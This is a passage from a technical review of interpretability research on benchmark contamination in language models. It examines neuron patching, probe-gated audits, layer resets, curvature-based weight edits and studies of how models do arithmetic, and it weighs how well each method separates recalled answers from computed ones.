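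C = (A_con − A′_con) + 1 − (A_un − A′_un),

where A is a copy's accuracy before patching and A′ its accuracy afterwards. A group that has no effect scores 1. The score rises if patching hurts the contaminated copy and falls if it hurts the uncontaminated one. Because there are so many neurons, Zhu and colleagues tested them in blocks of 512.

They then patched more and more of the top-ranked neurons. At about 5,000, the contaminated copy had dropped to roughly the level of the uncontaminated one, which had barely changed. At 20,000, both got worse. They therefore chose 5,000, which is 1.4 percent of the neurons in LLaMA 2 7B. The table shows that model's accuracy on the 657 test problems. The last column gives the share of the gain over the base model that patching removed.

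| Fine-tuning data | Before patching (%) | After patching (%) | Share of gain removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 18.5 | 18.5 | – |
| Test problems, once | 40.5 | 27.0 | 61 |
| Test problems, five times | 80.0 | 30.2 | 81 |
| Reworded test problems, five times | 46.5 | 26.8 | 70 |
| GSM8K training set | 35.0 | 28.5 | 39 |
| General instructions only | 20.2 | 21.5 | – |

Patching removed most of the gain from training on five copies of the test problems, and it barely changed the score of the model trained on general instructions. But the second model is a weak control because it had gained only 1.7 points from its training. A patch that turned it back into the base model would also have left its score almost unchanged.

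The model trained on the GSM8K training set is a better control because training had raised its score by 16.5 points, a gain that patching could reduce. Its training data were legitimate, so recalled test answers can't explain the gain. Patching still removed 6.5 of those points. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to an "input shortcut", meaning that the model had adapted to the fixed format of GSM8K questions. However, training on GSM8K also teaches a model arithmetic and solution templates, and the patch may have removed some of that.

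Two other results favour their explanation. On MAWPS, another collection of arithmetic word problems, patching raised the score of the model trained on the GSM8K training set from 39.9 to 45.2 percent, so the model hadn't lost its general skill with such problems. A model trained on SVAMP, a third collection, scored 37.8 percent on MAWPS, up from 29.1 for the base model, and kept nearly all of that gain after patching (37.0 percent).

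A result for Llama 3 8B Instruct suggests the opposite. The GSM8K training set raised its score from 61.0 to 66.2 percent. Patching lowered it to 61.6, removing almost all of the gain, though changes of about five points are noisy with so few problems. In either case, the neurons affect more than recalled answers, so a researcher can't treat them as a recall circuit.

These neurons also don't seem to store the answers to particular problems. Zhu and colleagues selected them only for their effect on GSM8K, but patching them also lowered accuracy in LLaMA 2 models that had seen other test sets five times. Accuracy fell from 83.2 to 38.5 percent on MAWPS, where the base model scored 29.1 percent, and from 29.6 to 12.8 percent on MATH, where it scored 8.5 percent. The neurons may help the model use stored text of any kind, or they may carry much of what this sort of fine-tuning changes.

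Zhu and colleagues also patched 19 public models built on LLaMA 2 or Mistral. One of them, llamaRAGdrama, fell from 45.2 to 21.7 percent on GSM8K. It had scored only 15.5 percent on the mathematics part of MixEval, a newer benchmark. Across all the models, the patched scores had a rank correlation above 0.95 with the MixEval scores. The unpatched scores in the same list already had a rank correlation of 0.92 with MixEval, so most of the agreement comes from the large differences in ability between the models.

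### Damage to clean abilities

Patching changed the scores of Zhu and colleagues' LLaMA 2 models on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, by less than two points. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) later found much more damage in *When Benchmarks Leak*, which compared several ways of suppressing contamination on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. They trained contaminated copies on three repetitions of some benchmark items and clean copies on none.

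Their own method slightly changes the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the question's tokens, without changing the neurons. A small network learns to choose these changes so that the contaminated model's output resembles the base model's. The table shows accuracy in percent on items the contaminated copies had seen.

| Model and benchmark | Clean copy | Contaminated copy | Neurons patched | Embeddings changed |
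|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, MMLU | 67.0 | 90.5 | 41.6 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5, TruthfulQA | 55.5 | 97.6 | 68.4 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 57.6 | 92.1 | 69.0 | 74.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 47.4 | 98.6 | 81.8 | 53.6 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 45.1 | 89.2 | 38.0 | 45.8 |

If the clean copy's score is a fair estimate of q, neuron patching left a lot of score inflation in Llama 3 but lowered Qwen2.5's MMLU score far too much, to 25 points below that of a model that had never seen the items. On whichever of the two benchmarks a model hadn't trained on, neuron patching lowered scores by 6 to 26 points, while changing the embeddings lowered them by 1 to 4.

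Chai and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method and may have put less effort into tuning it. They also used different benchmarks and mostly different models. Still, the damage they found is a reason not to assume that a patch spares a model's clean abilities without measuring them in that model.

Their experiments also show that suppressing contamination in this broad sense isn't the same as suppressing recalled answers. After training on part of TruthfulQA, Llama 3 scored 92.8 percent on TruthfulQA questions it had never seen, compared with 45.2 percent for the clean copy. The model must have learned something about the benchmark as a whole, such as what its correct options tend to look like. Changing the embeddings also lowered this score, to 55.3 percent. That is useful to an evaluator who wants a fair score, but a researcher studying how recall works can't tell which of the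 two effects the intervention removed.

### The need for a clean base model

Both methods treat the base model as uncontaminated. If the base model already recalls 624 for the James item, patching copies the activations behind that recall into the fine-tuned model. The methods can therefore reveal only contamination introduced after the base model was trained. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the base models were clean and couldn't rule out that these had also been trained on the benchmarks.

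Chai and colleagues tested how much contamination of the reference model matters by training it on some of the test items. Their results hardly changed when it had seen up to 30 percent of them. This suggests the method tolerates mild contamination, but the reference had still seen much less of the benchmark than the model being corrected. The method relies on differences between the two models, so it cannot correct for answers that both recall.

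Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of more than half of the MATH-500 questions before any reinforcement learning. Studies of recall in this model therefore can't use the base model as an uncontaminated baseline.

### The perplexity paradox

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* asks why this model's MATH-500 score rises when RLVR rewards it for wrong answers. The researchers hypothesise that the model had already stored the answers and that the training opened a shortcut to them.

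Their first piece of evidence is a change in perplexity, measured before training and after 50, 100 and 150 steps with incorrect rewards. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the correct answers fell while the perplexity of the full text, including the problem, rose. They call this the perplexity paradox and take it to mean that the model was getting worse at language while strengthening a link from the prompt to a stored answer. In Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, both measures rose. On LiveMathBench, which Qwen couldn't have seen, perplexity stayed high.

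A simpler explanation for the rise in prompt perplexity is that RLVR rewards only the final answer, so nothing in the training keeps the model good at predicting the wording of problems. That also fits the rise in Llama and OLMo, where the researchers found no memorisation. Only Qwen shows a fall in answer perplexity, but it is also the only model with a large rise in accuracy, and any model that gets better at reaching the right answers will normally give them higher probabilities. We would also expect high perplexity on LiveMathBench from a model that solves few of its problems.

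Changing the numbers in MATH-500 problems would distinguish between the explanations. If the training only strengthened stored answers, it shouldn't lower the perplexity of the new correct answers.

### The anchor and adapter layers

To locate the shortcut, the researchers took activations from Qwen2.5-Math-7B after spurious training, copied them into the base model one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this recovered. Copying MLP activations recovered more than copying attention activations. Recovery was high from the early layers up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21.

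They also replaced the weight matrices inside each MLP with uninformative ones and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. For two of the three matrices, the effect peaked at layers 21 and 22. From these results, they propose that layers 18 to 20 are a "functional anchor" that triggers retrieval, and that later layers, especially 21 and 22, are "structural adapters" that reshape the residual stream to fit the retrieved answer.

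Two measurements point to layers 18 to 20. A linear probe at layer 20 best separated the problems the researchers considered leaked from the others, and the two groups' paths through the residual stream diverged fastest at layers 18 to 20. The copying experiment alone doesn't single out these layers, because earlier layers recovered about as much. The copying pattern also did not appear in Qwen3-8B, although that model showed signs of having memorised the benchmark too. The researchers suggest that spurious training activates its memory less strongly.

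Their logit-lens example shows how hard it is to recognise a stored answer from individual runs. The problem asks for the sum of the two bounds on x in the inequality −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8. The solution is −1 < x < 5, so the answer is 4. In a successful run, the MLP in layer 19 gave an early signal and the one in layer 23 then strongly promoted "4". In a failed run, the model answered 3, yet the MLPs in layers 23 to 25 still promoted "4". The researchers take this as a sign that these layers hold the memorised answer and keep supplying it.

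However, 4 also appears in the working of the failed run. The model correctly reached −2 < x − 1 < 4 but did not add 1 to the upper bound, so it added −1 and 4 and got 3. The MLPs may have promoted "4" because the model had just written it. The successful run derives −1 + 5 = 4 before giving the answer, so the layers may have been carrying a computed result there too.

### Resetting layers to their earlier weights

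A stronger test of the proposed circuit is to undo the training in only some layers. The researchers restored the base model's MLP weights in the trained model, first in the anchor layers and then in the adapter layers. The table shows percentage accuracy on the problems they considered leaked.

| Benchmark | Base model | Trained model | Anchor layers reset | Adapter layers reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
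| MATH-500 | 78 | 98 | 86 | 92 |
| MinervaMath | 50 | 88 | 72 | 78 |

Resetting the three anchor layers removed 12 of the 20 points that the training had added on MATH-500. Accuracy stayed almost the same on "stable" problems, which the model had solved both before and after training.

The 12-point drop is small and may amount to six problems, since the published percentages are all even numbers, which would fit samples of 50. Replacing the anchor weights with random ones lowered accuracy to 34 percent, but random weights in three consecutive layers would probably damage any kind of processing.

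The reverse experiment gave less support to the proposed circuit. The researchers kept the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22 and reset all the others. If these layers were enough to retrieve the answers, the resulting model should have beaten the base model. On MinervaMath it scored 46 percent, slightly below the base model's 50. With trained weights only in the adapter layers, it scored 32 percent. Mixing weights from two versions of a model can itself hurt performance, which could also explain some of the losses in the first experiment.

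### Which problems count as leaked

All these comparisons depend on how the researchers chose the leaked problems. They had no access to the training data, so they counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before the spurious training and right afterwards. Recall could explain such a change, but so could learning the expected format. Wu and colleagues found that a chat template lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by more than 20 points before reinforcement learning, so training that only taught the model to handle the prompt could turn many wrong answers into right ones.

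Luck is a third reason. Suppose a model solves each problem in one half of a benchmark 95 percent of the time and each problem in the other half 50 percent of the time. It attempts every problem twice, with no training in between. Of the problems it gets wrong and then right, 84 percent belong to the harder half, so it would solve only 57 percent of this group on a third attempt. It would solve 85 percent of the problems it got right both times. The first group would therefore look more fragile than the second even if the model recalled no answers.

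The published results suggest that something like this did happen. The leaked MATH-500 problems were chosen because the base model got them wrong, so it should score near zero on them, but it scored 78 percent. Leaked problems are also defined as ones the trained model got right, but in a repeat of the analysis with a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math, the trained model solved only 39.5 percent of its 38 leaked problems. Resetting the anchor layers lowered this to 2.6 percent, or one problem. The drop is large, but the model already solved these problems unreliably.

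The stable MATH-500 problems come from the same source as the leaked ones, so differences in subject, wording or typesetting are unlikely to explain why resetting the anchor layers affected only the leaked group. But the stable problems are probably easier, since the model solved them twice, and a model can still solve easy problems after an intervention that makes it fail harder ones.

The stable group can also include problems Qwen had already seen, because the researchers' definition counts a problem as stable if Qwen had memorised it well enough to answer it before the training. Many of the most strongly recalled answers may therefore be in the group meant to represent reasoning. The reset doesn't test those answers, because the base model's weights in layers 18 to 20 could already retrieve them.

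LiveMathBench is a useful control for format learning. Recall can't explain why the model went from wrong to right on some of its problems, and accuracy on those problems stayed at 70 percent under every reset. If the anchor layers had learned only the format, resetting them should have lowered this score too. There must be few such problems, though, since the model solves only about a fifth of the benchmark.

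On LiveMathBench, the stable problems were instead more sensitive to the resets. The researchers attribute this to other differences between the two groups. But if such differences can make one group more sensitive on clean data, they can do the same on MATH-500.

A better way to select leaked problems would be to pair each original with a version that uses different numbers. The researcher would call a problem leaked only if training greatly raised the model's accuracy on the original but not on the changed version. Format learning and luck should affect both versions alike.

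### Steering individual neurons

The researchers next changed the strength of single neurons in the trained model. In each layer they chose the ten with the highest value of

s = |k| · (1 + λ · o),

where k is the neuron's activation, λ is a constant, and o is the share of the correct answer's tokens among the ten tokens that the neuron promotes most. They then multiplied the chosen activations by a factor between 0 and 3. In layer 18, weakening the neurons lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points, and strengthening them raised it by 4.4. On the clean benchmark there was no consistent pattern.

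The selection uses the correct answer, so the gains are hard to interpret. Strengthening a neuron that promotes the token "4" makes the answer 4 more likely whether or not the model has stored it.

In one example, the model had to sum an infinite series of fractions built from Fibonacci numbers. The correct answer is 2, but the model normally got it wrong. When the researchers tripled the neurons' strength, it wrote out partial sums that had already reached 2.519 and were still rising, then concluded that they approach 2. Its working clearly didn't produce the answer. The model may have recalled it, but the researchers may also have supplied it by strengthening neurons that promote "2". Repeating the experiment with neurons chosen to promote a wrong answer would show how well steering can produce an answer the model hasn't stored.

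The effects are also small compared with the variation between layers. Across all 28 layers, accuracy ranges from 32.5 to 57.5 percent in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests that each setting was tested on about 40 problems.

### The probe-gated audit

The intervention suppresses neurons only on prompts that show signs of leakage, because suppressing them on every prompt would be a crude way to audit a model. A linear probe at layer 19 scores each prompt for these signs. If the score is above that of 99 percent of a set of control prompts, the 50 neurons in that layer that matter most to the probe run at half strength.

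| Problems | Gate triggered | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy with the gate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, wrong before training and right after | 79 of 128 | 100 | 85.16 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 30 | 30 |
| LiveMathBench | 0 of 100 | 21 | 21 |
| OlymMATH (easy, English) | 0 of 100 | 7 | 7 |
| Omni-MATH sample | 3 of 100 | 36 | 35 |

The model no longer produced 19 of the 128 suspect answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* concludes that those 19 depended on the shortcut and that the audit does not harm performance on fresh benchmarks.

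The second conclusion follows from the gate alone. It never triggered on AIME 2025, LiveMathBench or OlymMATH, so the researchers weakened no neurons there. To test whether suppression leaves computation intact, they would have to apply it to fresh problems even when the gate doesn't trigger. The low trigger rate is also to be expected, because a threshold at the 99th percentile should trigger on about 1 percent of prompts that resemble the controls, and it triggered on 3 of the 330 prompts from the four fresh benchmarks.

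The p-value for the 19 lost answers, 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, is also misleading. It tests whether losses outnumber gains, but this group started at 100 percent and so couldn't gain. Any disturbance that changed 19 of its answers would give the same p-value. Halving 50 random neurons in layer 19 for the same 79 problems could show whether an arbitrary disturbance has a similar effect.

The gate may also be responding to the style of MATH problems. MATH-500 problems share a source and a way of writing formulas that the fresh benchmarks may lack, and Nabi found that a classifier using only a question's words could separate mathematics from factual questions almost perfectly. Style alone can't explain the probe's results if the probe separates leaked from stable problems within MATH-500, as the researchers' earlier probes did. But the leaked problems are probably harder, so the gate could be responding to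 hard problems written in the MATH style.

A low trigger rate on stable MATH-500 problems would rule out style as the only cause, but a high rate would be ambiguous because the model has probably seen many of those problems too. Renumbered problems would give a clearer answer. For example, changing the inequality to −6 < 2(x − 1) < 8 keeps the style and difficulty the same but changes the correct answer from 4 to 3. A gate that detects a stored answer should trigger less often on such versions, though one that detects a familiar question might still trigger.

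The gate left 60 of the 79 triggered answers correct. The model may have computed those answers or recalled them by another route. Renumbering the problems could also help distinguish these cases. If the model can't solve the renumbered version of a problem but still answers the original correctly, it is probably still recalling the answer despite the suppression.

### A narrower geometry on leaked problems

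All these interventions target particular neurons or layers. Xie, Cao and colleagues, in *A Narrowing Geometry in Contaminated Reasoning* (2026), look instead at the overall shape of a model's activations. Their signal is the mutual information between the model's representations of a problem and the corresponding gradients, which describe how the loss would respond to small changes. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If both follow a joint normal distribution, it is

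I = −½ · Σ ln(1 − ρᵢ²),

where the ρᵢ are the correlations between matched directions in the two sets of vectors. With invented correlations of 0.9 and 0.6, I is 1.05. If they weaken to 0.8 and 0.5, it falls to 0.65.

Mutual information was about the same for leaked and clean problems in the base model, but lower for leaked problems in the contaminated model. This is a better test than comparing two benchmarks in a single model, because any effect of style or difficulty should already appear in the base model.

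Xie, Cao and colleagues' explanation is that contamination narrows the model's computation. Most of the variation in its activations lies along a few directions, and a few directions are enough to reproduce most of each module's output. On leaked problems, the link between representations and gradients weakens within this narrow space. When they changed only how the variation was spread across directions, the number of dimensions the computation used also changed, so the spread seems to be a cause and not just a side effect.

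The signal may still reflect how well the model predicts the text, rather than recall. A model predicts memorised text almost perfectly, so its loss is close to zero, and the small gradients that remain may be mostly noise. Mutual information would then fall for any text that the model predicts very well, including easy problems that it learned to solve during the same training. The right control would be new problems that the contaminated model predicts equally well.

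The repair, top-subspace suppression, weakens activations along the dominant directions, which makes the contaminated model's reasoning follow the base model's more closely. *A Narrowing Geometry in Contaminated Reasoning* reports that average consistency with the base model was up to 11.03 percentage points higher with this repair than with the best competing method.

Consistency with the base model is also a questionable target. If the base model gets the James item wrong, a repaired model that makes the same mistake counts as consistent. A repair could score well by undoing everything the model learned in fine-tuning, including useful skills. If the base model is contaminated, the repaired model may also recall the same answers again. Altered problems would give a target independent of the base model. After a successful repair, a model that used to answer 624 for the 4-page letter should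 do so less often, and a model that could already compute 832 should still do so.

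## Where recall and computation share the same machinery

An intervention can remove recall and leave computation intact only if the two differ somewhere inside the model. Researchers trying to localise contamination usually look for this difference in particular layers or neurons. But a recalled answer may depend on many of the same parts of the model as a computed one, and a model that computes an answer may still recall some of the arithmetic results it uses.

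### Memorised wrong answers

*Reason to Rote* trained small transformers from scratch on data that included some wrong answers. A model can't derive these wrong answers from the questions, so it has to memorise them.

The first task was to add two four-digit numbers. Of the 40,000 training sums, 5 percent had a random wrong answer that differed from the correct one in every digit. For example, the answer to 3012 + 2473 was listed as 7143 instead of 5485. The second task was to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" from facts that appeared separately in the training data. The model had to work out that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen. Of the 6,400 training questions, 320 had a wrong name as the answer.

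The addition model learned to add before it memorised the wrong answers. By step 4,000 of 12,000, it gave the correct answer to almost all of the mislabelled problems, although it had been trained only on wrong answers to them. After step 5,000, it began to switch to the wrong answers. By the end of training, it reproduced nearly all of them and still solved nearly all of the new problems.

The model also kept working towards the correct sums after memorising the wrong ones. One layer before the last, the logit lens showed the correct first digit for about 50 percent of the mislabelled problems and the memorised one for about 10 percent. At the last layer, the figures were about 0 and 100 percent. A model that adds only the thousands digits would also get the first digit right about half the time, so the sum may have been unfinished when the memorised answer replaced it. A larger model with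 the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture, trained on this task, showed the same two stages. On the questions about people, a linear probe at layer 5 recovered the correct name more than 30 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing.

Even if the correct answer is present, the memorised one may not depend on it. To test this, the researchers erased the signal for the intermediate person, Drew, from the residual stream. If the model had simply stored a wrong name for the whole question, it could recall that name without this signal. Erasing the signal made the memorised names substantially less likely, especially at layer 2, though it hurt correct answers on new questions more.

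Memorising a wrong answer can change a single neuron only slightly. In one case, the training data gave the answer to 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. The neuron that mattered most for this memorised answer normally responds to results between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. Its activation on this sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18 when the model memorised the wrong answer, but its overall pattern of responses stayed largely the same. When the researchers put the earlier activations of a higher MLP layer back into the final model, it became much worse at recalling the wrong answers but could still solve new sums.

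So recall and computation can share neurons and still respond differently to an intervention. Comparing circuits could miss this, because the same neuron may belong to both circuits and differ only in its activation. The result also weakens the evidence that probes give for computation. If a probe finds the 12 pages per week inside a model that answers 624 to the James item, the model may have worked out that quantity and still have recalled the final answer.

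Most benchmark answers are right, though, which limits how far these findings apply to contamination. A wrong answer forces the model to override what it computes. If a model can already compute 624, training on the correct answer creates little pressure to memorise it. If it can't yet solve the problem, it may have no computation to build on, and recall might look more like a simple lookup. Repeating the experiment with correct answers to problems beyond the model's ability would test this.

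### Removing low-curvature directions

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used loss curvature to look for a difference between memorisation and reasoning in a model's weights. Curvature describes how sharply the loss rises as the weights move from their trained values in a given direction. For a single memorised text, the curvature is high in some directions because a small change to the weights can make the model lose the exact wording.

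These directions differ from text to text, so their average curvature is low. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 50 for a single text and 0 for 99 others, while another has a curvature of 2 for all 100. Their averages are 0.5 and 2. Deleting the directions with low average curvature should therefore remove what only a few texts use and keep what many texts share.

The exact curvature of a large model is impractical to compute, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. They ran OLMo 2 7B on about 20 million tokens and recorded the activations going into each MLP weight matrix and the gradients coming back to it. From the gradients they found a set of directions uᵢ with strengths λᵢ, and from the activations a set of directions vⱼ with strengths μⱼ. They could then write the matrix W as a sum of components, one for each pair of directions:

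W = Σ cᵢⱼ · uᵢvⱼᵀ.

The approximate curvature of a component is λᵢ · μⱼ. They kept the components with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60 percent of the total, and deleted the rest. They edited two of the three weight matrices in each of layers 23 to 25. They chose these layers by searching for where the edit worked best.

The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the edited model's score as a percentage of the original score.

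| Task | Before (%) | After (%) | Kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106 |
| Computer science questions (MMLU-Pro) | 26.1 | 26.3 | 101 |
| TriviaQA, with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83 |
| Mathematics questions (MMLU-Pro) | 23.4 | 15.8 | 68 |
| GSM8K | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40 |
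| Reciting historical quotes | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16 |
| Reciting training text | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3 |

Merullo and colleagues summarise the pattern as a spectrum in which logical reasoning kept 95 to 106 percent of its original score, mathematics 66 to 74 percent, and verbatim recitation 3 to 16 percent. Multistep arithmetic fell below their range for mathematics.

On one GSM8K problem, the edited model still worked out which numbers to add but got the sum wrong. In the problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models wrote the same steps and correctly found 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse. The original model then added 20 + 80 + 160 and got 260, while the edited model got 220. Merullo and colleagues note that the two models' solutions were not always this similar.

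Contamination can't explain the whole loss. If OLMo 2 had memorised GSM8K answers, the edit might have removed some of them, but the model also got much worse at generated two-digit additions and subtractions. Merullo and colleagues allow that the model may have memorised these sums, or may calculate them precisely, using weight directions that few other tasks need. In either case, the weight directions involved would have low average curvature.

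Repeating their test of facts on sums could help decide between these explanations. The edit barely changed the model's accuracy on the most common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78 percent. If the model also memorises sums, the edit should reduce accuracy more on rare sums than on common ones with numbers of similar size. If it calculates them, a sum's frequency in training should matter much less. OLMo 2's training data are public, so researchers could count how often each sum appears.

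Results from a rival method, BalancedSubnet, suggest that a model can lose some memorised text without losing as much arithmetic. The method learns which weights to switch off from examples of the text to be forgotten. It cut recitation of similar training text to 6 percent, while the model kept 90 percent of its GSM8K score. But the model could still recite 60 percent of the historical quotes, so BalancedSubnet had removed a much narrower range of memorised text than the curvature edit. The curvature edit removes a wider range because it deletes anything that few inputs use, which may be why it also harms arithmetic.

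### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four models, including Llama 3 8B, answer short arithmetic prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used activation patching to find a circuit that reproduced 96 percent of the model's performance. In this circuit, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLPs in the second half of the model then produce the answer.

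About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for these MLPs to perform their role in the arithmetic. Many of the neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and makes numbers in that range more likely as the answer. Others respond when a number is even or lies in a certain range. No single neuron stores the fact that 226 − 68 is 158, but the small effects of many neurons can add up to that answer. For instance, if one neuron promotes results from 150 to 180, another promotes results that end in 8, and a third promotes results below 165, only 158 is promoted by all three.

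Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the important neurons to patterns of this kind. When they disabled all the neurons for one pattern at a time, accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern fell from about 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on prompts that didn't fit. In Pythia 6.9B, disabling 25 neurons per layer whose patterns fit the prompt brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

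They call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and place it between an algorithm and memorisation. The model has memorised many rules, but it can combine them to solve a sum it has never seen. But the researchers defined the patterns by hand, so they might have missed a more systematic method that produces the same activations.

### Arithmetic as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed such a method. They found that models represent a number a partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles. Their formula for the representation uses the nine quantities

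a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Numbers with the same last digit share a position on the circle with T = 10, and all even numbers share a position on the circle with T = 2. Together with the straight line for size, the circles form a generalised helix.

To add two numbers, the model adds their angles. For 27 + 35, 27 is at seven tenths of a turn on the circle for 10, and 35 is at five tenths. They add up to twelve tenths, which is the same position as two tenths, so the last digit is 2. On the circle for 100, 27 hundredths and 35 hundredths of a turn make 62 hundredths. This circle alone would be enough if the model were perfectly precise, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. On the circle for 10 they are 36 degrees apart, which makes small errors less harmful.

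In GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers together. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. To test whether the model uses this representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's real activations with the nine-quantity fit. This raised the logit of the correct answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations. Removing the helix from the residual stream hurt performance about as much as removing the number's whole representation.

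"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" does not identify the operation that turns the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models, and the helix fit was weaker for some tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5. A model may therefore use rotation alongside other methods.

### How the two accounts fit together

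In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) connected the two accounts in Llama 3.1 8B. They found 28 neurons in layer 18 that respond periodically to the sum, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron responds to a recognisable pattern, as in the bag of heuristics, and neurons with the same period together encode the sum's position on a circle. Disabling the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while disabling all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86 percent.

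The sums covered all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 1 to 100, so 28 neurons couldn't cover them by storing a few answers each. The model also uses the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8, gets 14 and turns this into February. When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. The reverse patch tended to produce 14.

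This is good evidence that Llama computes small sums in a general way, although the parts of the computation may be memorised. According to a review of Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, one feature in the model studied there responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. A pupil who adds column by column also recalls that 6 + 9 is 15, and we would still say the pupil computed the sum.

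The mechanism may differ in other models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found periodic number representations in many kinds of language model. But when models learned addition from scratch, how numbers were split into tokens determined whether these representations appeared. When each number was a single token, the solution also depended on the training algorithm.

Longer sums need carries as well. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3 4B add three ten-digit numbers, a task with far too many possible problems for a model to memorise. They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity,

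Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the column totals to the right of the current digit. In 123 + 392 + 136, the two columns to the right of the hundreds add up to 14 and 11, so Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. If Φ is close to a whole number, a little noise can push it over the threshold and make the digit wrong by one.

In Wen and colleagues' study of addition, probes could often find the correct digit even when the model wrote the wrong one. A wrong answer on an altered benchmark item, such as 822 for the 4-page letter, can therefore come from a small error in a real calculation, though this item needs multiplication.

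### Saying what a circuit recalls

A model can recall an answer, a worked solution, a solution template or a single arithmetic fact, so a claim that a circuit "recalls" or "computes" is ambiguous unless it specifies what is recalled or computed. One model might work out that a new problem requires 12 × 52 and then recall the product. Another might recall the template for a familiar problem and calculate the product by combining heuristics. Both would pass the test with changed numbers if they got the new product right.

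The edited OLMo model and Llama's answers about months show that these stages can fail separately. OLMo found the right numbers to add but got the sum wrong. Llama got some questions about months wrong, such as "twenty months after October". Patching its activations from those questions into an addition prompt still produced the correct sum (30 in this example) 63 percent of the time. Llama had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into the right month.

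A researcher could find out what a suspected recall component does by disabling it and testing the model on problems that share only some of these stages. For example, a problem that asks how many biscuits are in 12 boxes of 52 needs the same product as the James item, but none of the earlier steps. The table shows what we would expect if the model relies on the disabled component and has no other way to do the same job.

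| What the component does | James item | 4-page letter | Biscuits | "12 × 52 =" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls 624 for the James item | Fails | Works | Works | Works |
| Recalls the template | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| Recalls that 12 × 52 = 624 | Fails | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Multiplies in general | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The first and third rows differ only on the biscuits and the bare product. A researcher who compares only the original item with the 4-page letter could therefore mistake a stored arithmetic fact for a leaked benchmark answer.

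Real results may not match any single row. A model that can both recall and compute 624 may still answer the James item after losing one of those abilities. If the two abilities share neurons, as they did in the models trained on wrong answers, disabling those neurons could damage both.
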